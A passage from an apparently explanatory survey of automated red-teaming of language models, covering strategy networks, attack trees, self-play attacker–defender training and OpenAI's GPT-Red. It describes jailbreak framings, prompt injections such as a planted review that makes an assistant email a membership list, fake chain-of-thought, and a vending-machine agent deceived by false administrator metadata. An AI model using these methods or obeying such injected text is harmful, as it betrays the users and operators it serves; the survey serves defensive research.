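| Elimination | 1 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Puzzles | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

A flat refusal would lead to a different row of the matrix, in which puzzles might have the strongest link.

At β = 3, the last probability is about 0.0024, so the program would have about a 5% chance of trying puzzles at least once in twenty attempts after a hint. At β = 1, the chance would be about 85%. The tester can't determine β from the log, because the Ising model depends only on the product of β and J. They have to choose it based on how much exploration they want.

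Choosing by community also prevents near-copies of a strategy from making it more likely to be chosen. Suppose the library contains four debates with a link strength of 2 each, one elimination strategy and one puzzle. If the program weighted the six strategies separately at β = 1, it would choose a debate 89% of the time. With the debates grouped in one community, it would choose a debate 67% of the time, no matter how many more the attacker writes.

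### Strategies and responses with no record

Some later responses won't fit into a network built from past attempts. If the target model is updated and starts answering in riddles, its responses may not be similar enough to any earlier one to form a link. In the book-club network, a riddle would then become its own community, with no log and no useful row in the matrix. The program can choose evenly among the strategies until it has some results.

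A new strategy is harder to add because it competes with strategies that have already succeeded. A regularised fit gives it a link strength of 0. If it joined the three communities in the table, it would start with an 8% chance of being chosen at β = 1 and about 0.2% at β = 3, where the program would almost never test it. A network could add a bonus to new links, like the one in Red-Bandit's upper confidence bound rule.

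The program should also keep its original log, because new nodes can change the old communities. With the log, it can recount the same attempts under the new communities instead of starting over.

### Evidence that structure helps

Jung and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, report in the abstract that STAR-Teaming had a significantly higher attack success rate than existing methods and used less computation. They also say their experiments support the network's effectiveness and its value for explaining results. A stronger attacker could produce a higher success rate without the network, so an informative comparison would keep the attacker and the number of responses fixed and change only how the method organises its strategies.

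*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a tree, using target models that accept images as well as text. The root of the tree is the general aim of getting unsafe content, the branches are broad approaches, and the leaves are specific strategies that a second model turns into image-text pairs. The tree grows from a single example. A language model sorts the strategies, so the tree doesn't depend on embedding distances.

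The program tests each new strategy on 50 randomly chosen questions. It then either improves an existing strategy or asks for a new one, depending on whether any strategy succeeds more often than the threshold

max(0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1)

where N is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the most the tree can hold. With six strategies, the threshold is 24%. If the best one succeeds 50% of the time but the program has already refined it twice, the limit, the program moves to the next. If that one succeeds 30% of the time, the program refines it. At 20%, it would write a new strategy instead, after showing the language model the whole tree and asking for something different.

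Responses also guide the tree, though more coarsely than in STAR-Teaming. A model sorts each failure into a category such as direct refusal or insufficient harm, and the program stores the most common category with the strategy to help refine it later.

To test the tree, Li and colleagues replaced it with a flat list like those of AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer. They still gave the language model every existing strategy when it wrote a new one, but without the branches. The table shows the attack success rate on 500 questions, then a measure of how evenly the strategies are spread in embedding space.

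| Target model | Tree | Flat list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 96.4% / 2.72 | 94.8% / 2.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0% / 2.73 | 87.8% / 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% / 2.71 | 71.8% / 2.54 |

On GPT-4o, the gap of nearly 16 points is more than six times the standard error from sampling questions, but the gap of 1.6 points on Qwen could easily be chance. The standard error also excludes random variation in how the tree grew, which could matter with only 15 strategies. Still, the tree did better on all three models and on both measures, so organising the strategies probably helped the language model generate different ones. STAR-Teaming is instead designed to choose better among strategies it already has.

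The quality of the attacks mattered at least as much as the quality of the strategies. On the largest Qwen3-VL model, using a stronger model to plan the tree raised the success rate by 4.2 points, while using a stronger model to carry out the strategies raised it by 13.4 points.

TreeTeaming averaged 89.5% over 12 models and had the highest rate on every model except GPT-4o, where an older method reached 97.8%. But it could develop up to 15 strategies and revise each attack up to five times, while five of the baselines sent fixed attacks and got five responses to each. The comparison with the flat-list version is fairer because both versions had the same limits.

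### Reusing strategies on another model

Li and colleagues also found strong evidence that storing strategies works better than storing attacks. Attacks developed against DeepSeek-VL, a weaker model, succeeded 18.8% of the time when replayed on GPT-4o. When they transferred only the strategies and had the program write new attacks, the success rate was 81.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 29.4% and 82.8%. Some of the improvement comes from revision, since the program could change its new attacks after reading GPT-4o's responses, while the replayed attacks stayed the same.

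A tree grown on GPT-4o itself reached 87.6%, only about five or six points more. The strategies were evidently not very specific to the model on which the program had found them. This helps a team that wants to reuse a library, but it also suggests that learning which strategies suit a particular model may bring only a modest gain when the attacker adapts its attacks well.

The branches also helped people notice patterns that might have been harder to see in a list of finished attacks. For example, several successful strategies worked by distracting the model with something harmless. When the researchers added a distraction to an older attack method, its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5%.

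### A network for conversations

*NEXUS* (Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues, 2025) builds a new network for each goal and uses it for attacks that unfold over several messages. A language model lists topics related to the goal, and the program discards any topic whose similarity to an accepted one is above 0.8. The program then adds realistic scenarios to each topic, links them to people, equipment or rules, and writes a sequence of messages for each combination.

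NEXUS next tests these conversations on open models. A judge scores each response for harm from 1 to 5, and the program also measures how close the response is to the goal. It rewrites messages that add too little on either measure and drops sequences that remain weak. It sends only the best sequences to the target model, where the attacker can still rewrite a message after a refusal.

The printed rule for measuring progress appears to contain an error. It subtracts the sum of all earlier harm scores from the current one, so a conversation that scores 3, 4 and 5 would have a gain of −2 at the third message. Rafiei Asl and colleagues probably meant to subtract only the previous score, as they do for closeness to the goal.

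The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench. ActorAttack is an earlier method that builds conversations around people and things connected to the goal.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 84.5% | 66.5% | 79.0% |
| NEXUS | 94.8% | 68.6% | 98.4% |
| NEXUS without the network | 79.9% | 53.6% | 76.5% |
| NEXUS without rehearsal | 75.0% | 48.3% | 74.5% |

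Removing the network lowered the success rate by about 15 points on both commercial models and 22 on Llama 3. Removing the rehearsal lowered it slightly more on every model tested, so learning from responses was at least as important as planning a wide range of conversations. The version without the network wrote its conversations with a single simple method, so it may also have had fewer to choose from.

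NEXUS reports that its successful conversations were the most varied of the five methods it compares, scoring 0.38 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 0.30 for ActorAttack. Variety increased with the number of topics up to ten and then levelled off. The exact scores are hard to interpret because the printed formula can't produce a value below 0.5. It adds up the similarity of each pair of conversations once but divides the total by the square of the number of conversations, so even identical conversations would score slightly above 0.5. If the researchers averaged over all pairs instead, a score of 0.38 means an average similarity of 0.62.

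A NEXUS attack took an average of 43 seconds and 20 messages, fewer than for two other methods, but Rafiei Asl and colleagues say that the rehearsal can take 15 to 30 minutes per goal. NEXUS repeats the rehearsal for every goal, whereas a network like STAR-Teaming's can reuse its log.

### Where the links can mislead

A network's links depend on the embedding that defines its communities. A response community might group refusals about medicine rather than refusals worded in a similar way, and its links would then show which strategies work on medical goals. A tester can check for this by counting how many different goals each community covers. If most communities cover only one or two, the method of Beutel and colleagues, which removes the goal from the embedding, might help.

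The log must also record which strategy each attack actually used. TreeTeaming has a separate model check this and discards attacks that stray from their strategy. Without the check, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87.6% to 78.8%, and the attacks that the check would have removed succeeded only 14.6% of the time. Counting those failures against the intended strategy would make that strategy's link in the network too weak. A person who reviewed 200 attacks found that the check had wrongly accepted 15 and wrongly rejected three.

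The choice of judge also affects the links. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that uses Thompson sampling to decide which kind of risk to test next. Different pairings of attacker and judge led the search to different failures. When other models reviewed the verdicts, they largely agreed on whether a response had failed, but their reasons and risk scores were less consistent. That is a reason to fit a network to pass-or-fail verdicts, even though scores contain more information. *CART* also warns that its results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the search deliberately returns to weak spots. Logs from any adaptive attacker are biased in the same way.

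Even with a perfect judge, a link wouldn't necessarily be causal. The joint fit corrected the mistake about flattery because the log recorded both flattery and fiction, but it can't correct for anything the log leaves out, such as how hard each goal is. Suppose strategy makes no difference, and attempts succeed 70% of the time on easy goals and 10% on hard ones. If five-sixths of the fiction attempts were on easy goals, and only one-sixth of the others were, the log would show the same 60 and 20 successes as before. The program would again set J to 1.8 and keep choosing fiction. The tester can avoid this by choosing the strategy at random in a small share of attempts and fitting the links to those alone, or by comparing strategies on the same goals.

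Links can also go out of date. NEXUS's main targets and the two commercial models in TreeTeaming date from 2024 or earlier. Franco's tests suggest that attacks succeed far less often on recent models, so a new log would contain many more failures, and reliable links would take longer to find. Strategies may transfer to a newer model, as they did from DeepSeek-VL to GPT-4o, but their relative usefulness could change.

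### Even sampling and the number of weaknesses

A network makes it easy to spread attempts evenly over kinds of strategy, since setting β to 0 gives every community the same chance of being chosen. Whether this finds more weaknesses depends on what the communities represent. Suppose each community exploits a different weakness, and that after a hint, fiction succeeds 60% of the time, elimination 30% and puzzles 5%. The table shows the average results of twenty attempts with the same link strengths as before.

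| β | Successful attacks | Weaknesses found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 1.3 |

Even sampling finds almost one more weakness than the greediest setting, with about half as many successes.

But all three communities might work for the same reason. For example, the chatbot might fail to recognise a spoiler unless the request contains the word "ending". There would then be only one weakness, and every setting would find it almost every time. Sampling evenly would only reduce the number of successes, and a chart of the communities would make the weakness look like three separate problems.

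Embeddings compare the text of strategies, not why they work, so they can't distinguish these two cases. The developer could tell them apart by training the chatbot to resist fiction and then testing the other two communities again, much as the Auto-RT researchers attacked their models a second time after defending them. If elimination and puzzles still succeed as often as before, they probably exploit a different weakness.

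## Attackers and defenders trained against each other, 2025–2026

During a run, *Active Attacks* periodically attacks the model again after a defence. In self-play, this happens throughout training, as the attacker and the defender learn together. The defender trains on the attacks that work now, so they work less often later. The attacker then stops benefiting from repeating them, even if it gets no reward for novelty.

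The simplified attacker from earlier illustrates this. Pattern A succeeds 60% of the time, pattern B 50% and miscellaneous questions 4%. Suppose the attacker always uses whatever works best, and each round of training cuts the success rate of the pattern it used by a fifth. After one round A is down to 48%, so the attacker switches to B. B then falls to 40%, and the attacker goes back to A. After 25 rounds both patterns succeed less than 4% of the time. The best choice is now the miscellaneous questions, which the attacker stopped asking when the defender stayed the same.

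This only works if the defender retains what it has learned. If it lost its resistance to A while training against B, the attacker could switch between the two forever.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025. A single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request, and the defender receives only the rewritten version and responds to it. The model reasons in writing before each turn, but neither role has access to the other's reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.

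Half of the original requests are harmless so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker tries to make these harmless requests look suspicious enough that the defender refuses them.

The defender gains or loses points for the safety of its response, and again for refusing or answering when it should. The attacker gets the opposite score. If each part is worth one point, the results are:

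| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |

The attacker earns a further reward if its rewritten request matches the original in being harmful or harmless. Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format.

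Liu and colleagues also prove that a defender would be safe at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the defender still gave an unsafe response to one request. The attacker could send that request every time and always win. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that the proof doesn't show training will ever reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means whatever the judge accepts as safe. The proof also doesn't address the variety of attacks. No attack works at the equilibrium, so any variety has to come from the training that leads to it.

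### Counting the strategies in use

To test whether self-play kept the attacks varied, Liu and colleagues trained another attacker in the same way against a defender that didn't learn. They took about 250 attacks from near the end of each run and had GPT-4o label each one with its main tactic from WildTeaming's list of 35.

They summarised the labels with strategy entropy, which measures how evenly an attacker spreads its attacks over strategies. If strategy i makes up a share pᵢ of the attacks, the entropy is

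H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy (H) is measured in bits. An attacker that uses three strategies with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The effective strategy count, 2^H, is the number of equally used strategies that would give the same entropy. Here it is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The count is a little under three because the attacker uses one strategy more than the others.

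| | Self-play | Attacker trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Strategy entropy | 2.20 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Effective strategy count | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The attacker trained alone placed nearly every request in a detailed narrative. It also kept writing about disinformation campaigns, even when the original requests were about something else. The self-play attacker used a narrative in 28% of its attacks, softened the wording in 30%, and implied the harm without stating it in 24%.

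The count of 1.9 overstates how varied the attacker's tactics were when it was trained alone. Two tactics used equally would give a count of 2, but this attacker used one tactic six times out of seven, and several rare ones raised its entropy. The share of the most common tactic is a useful check on the count.

The gap was also smaller on harmless requests, where the entropies were 2.29 and 1.71 bits, so most of the narrowing happened on harmful requests, which are the ones a red team cares about.

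It is less clear that self-play discovered anything new. Measured by embeddings, its attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of the attacker trained alone. In a separate comparison on one model, they were only about 4% more varied than the attacks the model wrote before any training, so self-play seems mostly to have prevented a loss of variety. Liu and colleagues argue that the self-play attacks are novel because they have high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. They report that the original model's perplexity was 24.7 on self-play attacks and 8.6 on those of the attacker trained alone. But their appendix attributes the 8.6 to the untrained model's attacks, so the comparison can't show what self-play added over training the attacker alone. High perplexity can also result from odd wording.

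A learning defender wasn't enough by itself to keep attacks varied, either. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, self-play produced less varied attacks than training the attacker alone. Measurements in the next section also suggest that training the two sides together delays the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it.

The defender benefited more clearly. On a test of disguised harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 responded harmfully 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. The success rate of PAIR, which played no part in the training, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Results were weaker against X-Teaming, which attacks over several messages and whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%, a difference of five goals out of 50.

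Using one model for both roles saves memory, but the roles can interfere with each other. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the attacker refused about a quarter of the time when asked to write an attack, apparently because it had kept the original model's caution. The Qwen attackers refused at most about once in a thousand attempts.

### Adding a judge that learns

*TriPlay-RL*, from January 2026, uses three separate copies of a model as attacker, defender and judge, and trains them in turn. Several other models vote on how to label responses from the latest rounds, and the judge trains on these labeled responses to make its mistakes harder to exploit.

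Under this judge, the defender loses a point for an unsafe response, scores zero for a plain refusal, and gains a point for a safe and helpful response. Self-RedTeam's rules instead make refusal the best response to any harmful request, so a defender trained under them has no incentive to do more, such as offer a safer alternative.

The smaller judges remained poor. The 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 48.2% to 56.2% accuracy, and the 14-billion-parameter judge from 97.0% to 98.2%. The researchers tested on examples where two labelling methods agreed, which were probably the easier ones.

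TriPlay-RL also penalises attacks that resemble earlier successes. To separate the effect of this penalty from that of self-play, the researchers trained four attackers, two against a defender and a judge that were also learning, and two by themselves.

| Training | Diversity score | Success on Nemotron 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
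| Self-play only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with neither wrote almost the same attack every time. It had the highest success rate on Nemotron, which is easy to attack, and almost no success on Llama 3.1.

Self-play increased variety much more than the penalty did, even though the diversity score uses the same two similarity measures as the penalty and so should, if anything, favour it. Adding the penalty to self-play raised the score by only 0.074 and lowered success on Nemotron by more than five points.

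The attacker trained against models from other families as well as the main defender. This raised its success rate on all three models in a separate test. The researchers didn't report whether this training made the attacks more varied.

### How GPT-Red practises on its target

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, in July 2026. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack on the defender before submitting one, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker submits one rewritten request and gets a score.

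Suppose a book club has an assistant that can search the web and send email. A member asks it to find reviews of next month's novel. The attacker controls the text of one review, and its goal is to make the assistant email the membership list to a stranger. As OpenAI describes the training, one round would go like this:

1. The program picks a task, here finding the reviews, and one of several defenders.
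2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker. The attacker gets this information, along with the member's latest message and usually the original review.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, then submits a final attack. The program discards the defender's responses to the drafts.
4. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is 0.
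5. The program puts the attack into the review, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the member's request.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In step 3, the attacker saves a draft in a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool returns what the defender did, the judges' feedback and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. The attacker can then change one sentence and try again, or write a short program to generate variations. In one test, the defender's instructions contained a secret four-digit number, and GPT-Red learned to send queries that each ruled out a share of the remaining possibilities. If each query halves the possibilities, finding one of the 10,000 numbers takes at most 14 queries.

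OpenAI tested the tool with a model that had no special training as an attacker. For the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it could revise its drafts than when it made separate attempts, and the gap grew with more queries. In 2023, Chao and colleagues had found that PAIR gained little from longer conversations. Newer models probably make better use of what they learn from each response.

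### Keeping the attacks valid

An attacker with this much freedom can cheat. In the book-club example, it might rewrite the member's own request or change how the search tool works, which a dishonest reviewer couldn't do. GPT-Red can therefore change only one tool response, or a few unprivileged files, in each task. It can't change files that hold the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of a genuine tool response. Programs and language models enforce these rules.

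Jailbreak tasks need different checks. An attacker could paste harmful text into its request and ask the defender to translate it, which would produce a harmful response without giving the user anything new. OpenAI rejects such attacks and any that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

OpenAI judged by inspection that its checks on prompt injections were highly effective, but it doesn't report an error rate. Its examples suggest some scoring errors remained. One defender was told never to use Unicode symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules like this one. Such an attack reveals a flaw in the test rather than a weakness in the defender, and a defender trained on it might learn to avoid Chinese.

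### The scale of the training

GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls it the largest published safety training run but doesn't say how much computation it used. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four graphics processors. This difference in computation alone may make the two systems behave quite differently.

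The researchers adapted the training tasks from OpenAI's ordinary training data by giving the attacker control of a small part of each task. The attack could be in a web page, an email, a calendar entry, a code file or an image. As OpenAI's models learn to do more kinds of jobs, the attacker's training can expand to cover them. GPT-Red was trained less on images, attacks over several messages, and jailbreaks, so most of the evidence about it concerns prompt injections in text.

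### Why one defender wasn't enough

In OpenAI's early self-play experiments with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. When only the attacker was trained, it was even more likely to do this, and it did well against the defender it had trained with but less well against others. OpenAI gives no numbers for either result.

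Adding more defenders helped, especially when they resisted different kinds of attack. To see why, suppose there are three defenders, and a general attack succeeds 50% of the time on each. Three specialised attacks each succeed 90% of the time on one defender and 10% on the other two.

An attacker that faces only the first defender should always use the attack specialised for that defender. If it faces all three but can't tell them apart, it should always use the general attack, because each specialised attack has an average success rate of only 37%. In both cases the attacker ends up with a single attack. If it can test the defender first, it can choose the right specialised attack and succeed 90% of the time, but it has to keep all three specialised attacks. Using several defenders would therefore do little to increase the variety of attacks unless the attacker had something like GPT-Red's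 query tool.

In a similar experiment, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tested the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. The defenders didn't learn during the run, so the variety in the attacks must have come from differences between the defenders and not from self-play.

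The experiment doesn't show how many strategies the attacker had for each defender, because the attacks could have failed to transfer even if the attacker had only one.

OpenAI says "qualitative inspection" of the finished GPT-Red's attacks found strong diversity between attempts, even on the same task, but it doesn't report a strategy entropy or any other count. Its paper includes eight randomly chosen attacks, which differ in goal and setting. Some pose as routine software messages or as fields in a document. But at least three imitate the defender's reasoning, a strategy OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought. Eight examples are too few to estimate that strategy's share of all attacks. Labelling a few hundred attacks, as Liu and colleagues did, would take little effort compared with the training.

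OpenAI checked whether the attacker forgot old skills as it learned new ones. In a smaller self-play run, it saved versions of both models during training and tested each attacker against each defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. An attacker that only switched between two patterns wouldn't have improved in this way. The attacker's strategies also became more elaborate, progressing from plain commands to disregard earlier instructions to fake chain-of-thought, which appeared only after the defender had learned to resist simpler attacks.

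### Replaying the attacks on earlier models

OpenAI collected attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT models that GPT-Red hadn't trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often.

This suggests that the models had become harder to attack, though a new search on each one would probably have found more successful attacks. OpenAI also trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. If the paper is right, the newest model in the replay may have done better partly because it had been trained on similar attacks.

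### Comparison with human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, which GPT-Red had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while the human attackers succeeded in 13%.

Part of this lead comes from the chance to practise with the query tool. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to submit a single attack, and considerably better when it had the tool. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, so its training clearly helped too.

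OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would not. The competition scenarios already specified the goal and where to place the attack, so the test didn't measure much of what human red-teamers do, such as identifying that an email subject line or a shared calendar could carry an attack.

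Two other tests came closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent its attack to the real agent with false metadata that made it appear to come from an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

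The second test had ten tasks, and in each the attacker had to extract private data from a coding agent. The attacker could choose which task to try next and apply lessons from one task to another, much as AutoRedTeamer does with its memory. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. OpenAI ran each attacker three times, so the difference doesn't rest on a single run.

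### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, but uses its attacks to train the models it releases, starting with GPT-5.6. The researchers measured how often each attack in a set worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding from training. Depending on the test, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these held-out attacks.

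In another held-out exercise, GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. It adds that these rates apply to attempts in OpenAI's tests and are not the odds of a breach in real use.

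This figure can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios instead of attempts. An attacker who succeeds 3.77% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in 18 independent tries, so this rate may not deter someone who can send a thousand emails. But the test left out the additional safeguards that OpenAI's products add around the model, so real attacks should succeed less often.

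The exercise used new scenarios, but the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. GPT-5.6 could therefore do very well and still be weak against strategies that GPT-Red never tries. The attacks that people wrote for the competition provide a partial check. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them except one that the judge had wrongly marked as a success. The check is only partial because these attacks were replayed, and people who could study GPT-5.6 might write different ones.

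For strategies that GPT-Red did find, the training worked well. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests, which could have made it look safer than it was.

### Later use in GPT-6

OpenAI continued to use the method with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At those rates, an attacker would need about 330 independent tries, instead of 18, for an even chance of success.

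The jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra check more directly whether the model can resist unfamiliar attackers. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and the model still refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that work over several messages, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. These results are better evidence of general resistance than any test with GPT-Red alone. But they cover only jailbreaks, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would resist prompt injection by an unfamiliar attacker.

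The fixed tests also exaggerate the improvement over older models. OpenAI's attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI replayed jailbreaks found in earlier rounds as regression tests to make sure GPT-6 Astra resisted them, then tested the improvements with new attacks from its latest internal attackers.

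GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injection attempts. A score that high makes the test nearly useless for comparing future models, and it may also hinder self-play. An attacker trained only against a defender this robust would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts and have very little to learn from, although OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker. Auto-RT handled the same problem by rewarding attacks that worked on a weakened copy of the target. GPT-Red trained against both older and newer models. Keeping some older models in training would still give an attacker successes to learn from, though some would exploit weaknesses that the newest model no longer has.

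## Measured narrowing and the cost of repeated attacks, 2025–2026

OpenAI reported that its early self-play attackers settled on a narrow class of strategies, but gave no figures. Microsoft researchers measured this kind of narrowing in three studies from 2026. They trained their attackers with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that PISmith and several other recent attackers also use.

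In GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and training compares each attack's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely, and attacks with a negative one become less likely. Suppose an attacker sends 16 attacks to the book-club chatbot, and eight of them get the murderer's name. Each success has an advantage of about 1, and each failure about −1. If seven of the successes use the fictional frame and one asks about each suspect in turn, the fictional frame gets seven times as much reinforcement in total. If all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is 0, so these rewards don't change the attacker, even if the attacks are near-copies of each other.

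### An attacker that kept writing thrillers

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) introduced AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker first alone and then together with a defender. The paper's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker succeeded on 79.1% of unseen AdvBench goals against GPT-4.1 with a single message, up from 23.3% before training. A version that could send up to five messages reached 90.0%, and 88% to 93% on three models it had never trained against.

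The researchers read a sample of the single-message attacks and found that almost all of them presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. This problem was not visible in the success rates.

They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads probability over possible next tokens. One adds a bonus when the entropy of an attack's first five tokens falls too low, because the opening usually sets the strategy. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, adjusts how strongly each token affects training to keep entropy steady. The researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per goal.

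| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy-flow method changed the attacks very little. Its bonus lowered success by about ten points, and the attacks used documentaries, training courses and security consultants as pretexts as well as novels. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered the new pretexts a superficial change, because every attack still gave the request a harmless fictional or professional purpose. That judgment depends partly on how strategies are defined, since the novelist and the consultant might count as separate strategies under a finer classification. The bonus was also hard to tune, and raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made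 the attacks incoherent.

The comparison has no untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety the training removed.

### Attack diversity retention

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured that loss with attack diversity retention (ADR). The attacker was again the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small open Microsoft model. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice, both times on 16 attacks per goal for 96 goals. The defender then trained once to refuse attacks that had worked. HarmBench's classifier judged the attacks, and its pass-or-fail verdict was the attacker's only reward.

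After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 goals that it didn't train on. ADR compares the spread of these attacks with their spread before training:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0), summed over the goals b

Here d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between the attacks on goal b after u updates. Suppose the distance falls from 0.24 to 0.12 on one goal and from 0.16 to 0.14 on another. The sums are 0.40 before training and 0.26 after, so ADR is 0.26/0.40 = 0.65, and the attacks have lost 35% of their original spread.

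Because ADR is relative to the starting point, it can't show which of two attackers is more varied. An attacker that stays at 0.10 has an ADR of 1, while one that falls from 0.30 to 0.18 has an ADR of 0.6 but is still more varied.

Tava trained three attackers from different random seeds. The table shows ADR, followed by the share of goals the attacker achieved on its first attempt against the original, untrained defender.

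| Rounds completed | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 4% | 1 / 0% | 1 / 0% |
| 4 | 1.08 / 42% | 0.84 / 4% | 0.79 / 35% |
| 8 | 0.67 / 92% | 0.77 / 38% | 0.79 / 58% |
| 12 | 0.63 / 85% | 0.61 / 58% | 0.63 / 77% |

All three attackers lost between 37% and 39% of their spread while becoming far more successful. The loss came late in training, and two of the attackers first became more varied, with ADR reaching 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in Run 2. A team that checked only at the start of training could have concluded that the reward was increasing variety.

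Before training, Tava defined a substantial loss as an ADR whose whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75. The three runs met this standard only at the final check. Tava decided to stop there after seeing that the latest intervals were below 0.75, which makes the result look somewhat firmer than it is. The final check also wasn't very independent, because between 47% and 74% of its attacks had already appeared in the sample just before it.

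A program also sorted the successful training attacks into seven families of strategy. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Over the same period, requests to change the format of the content, for example into a summary or code, fell from 53% to 16%.

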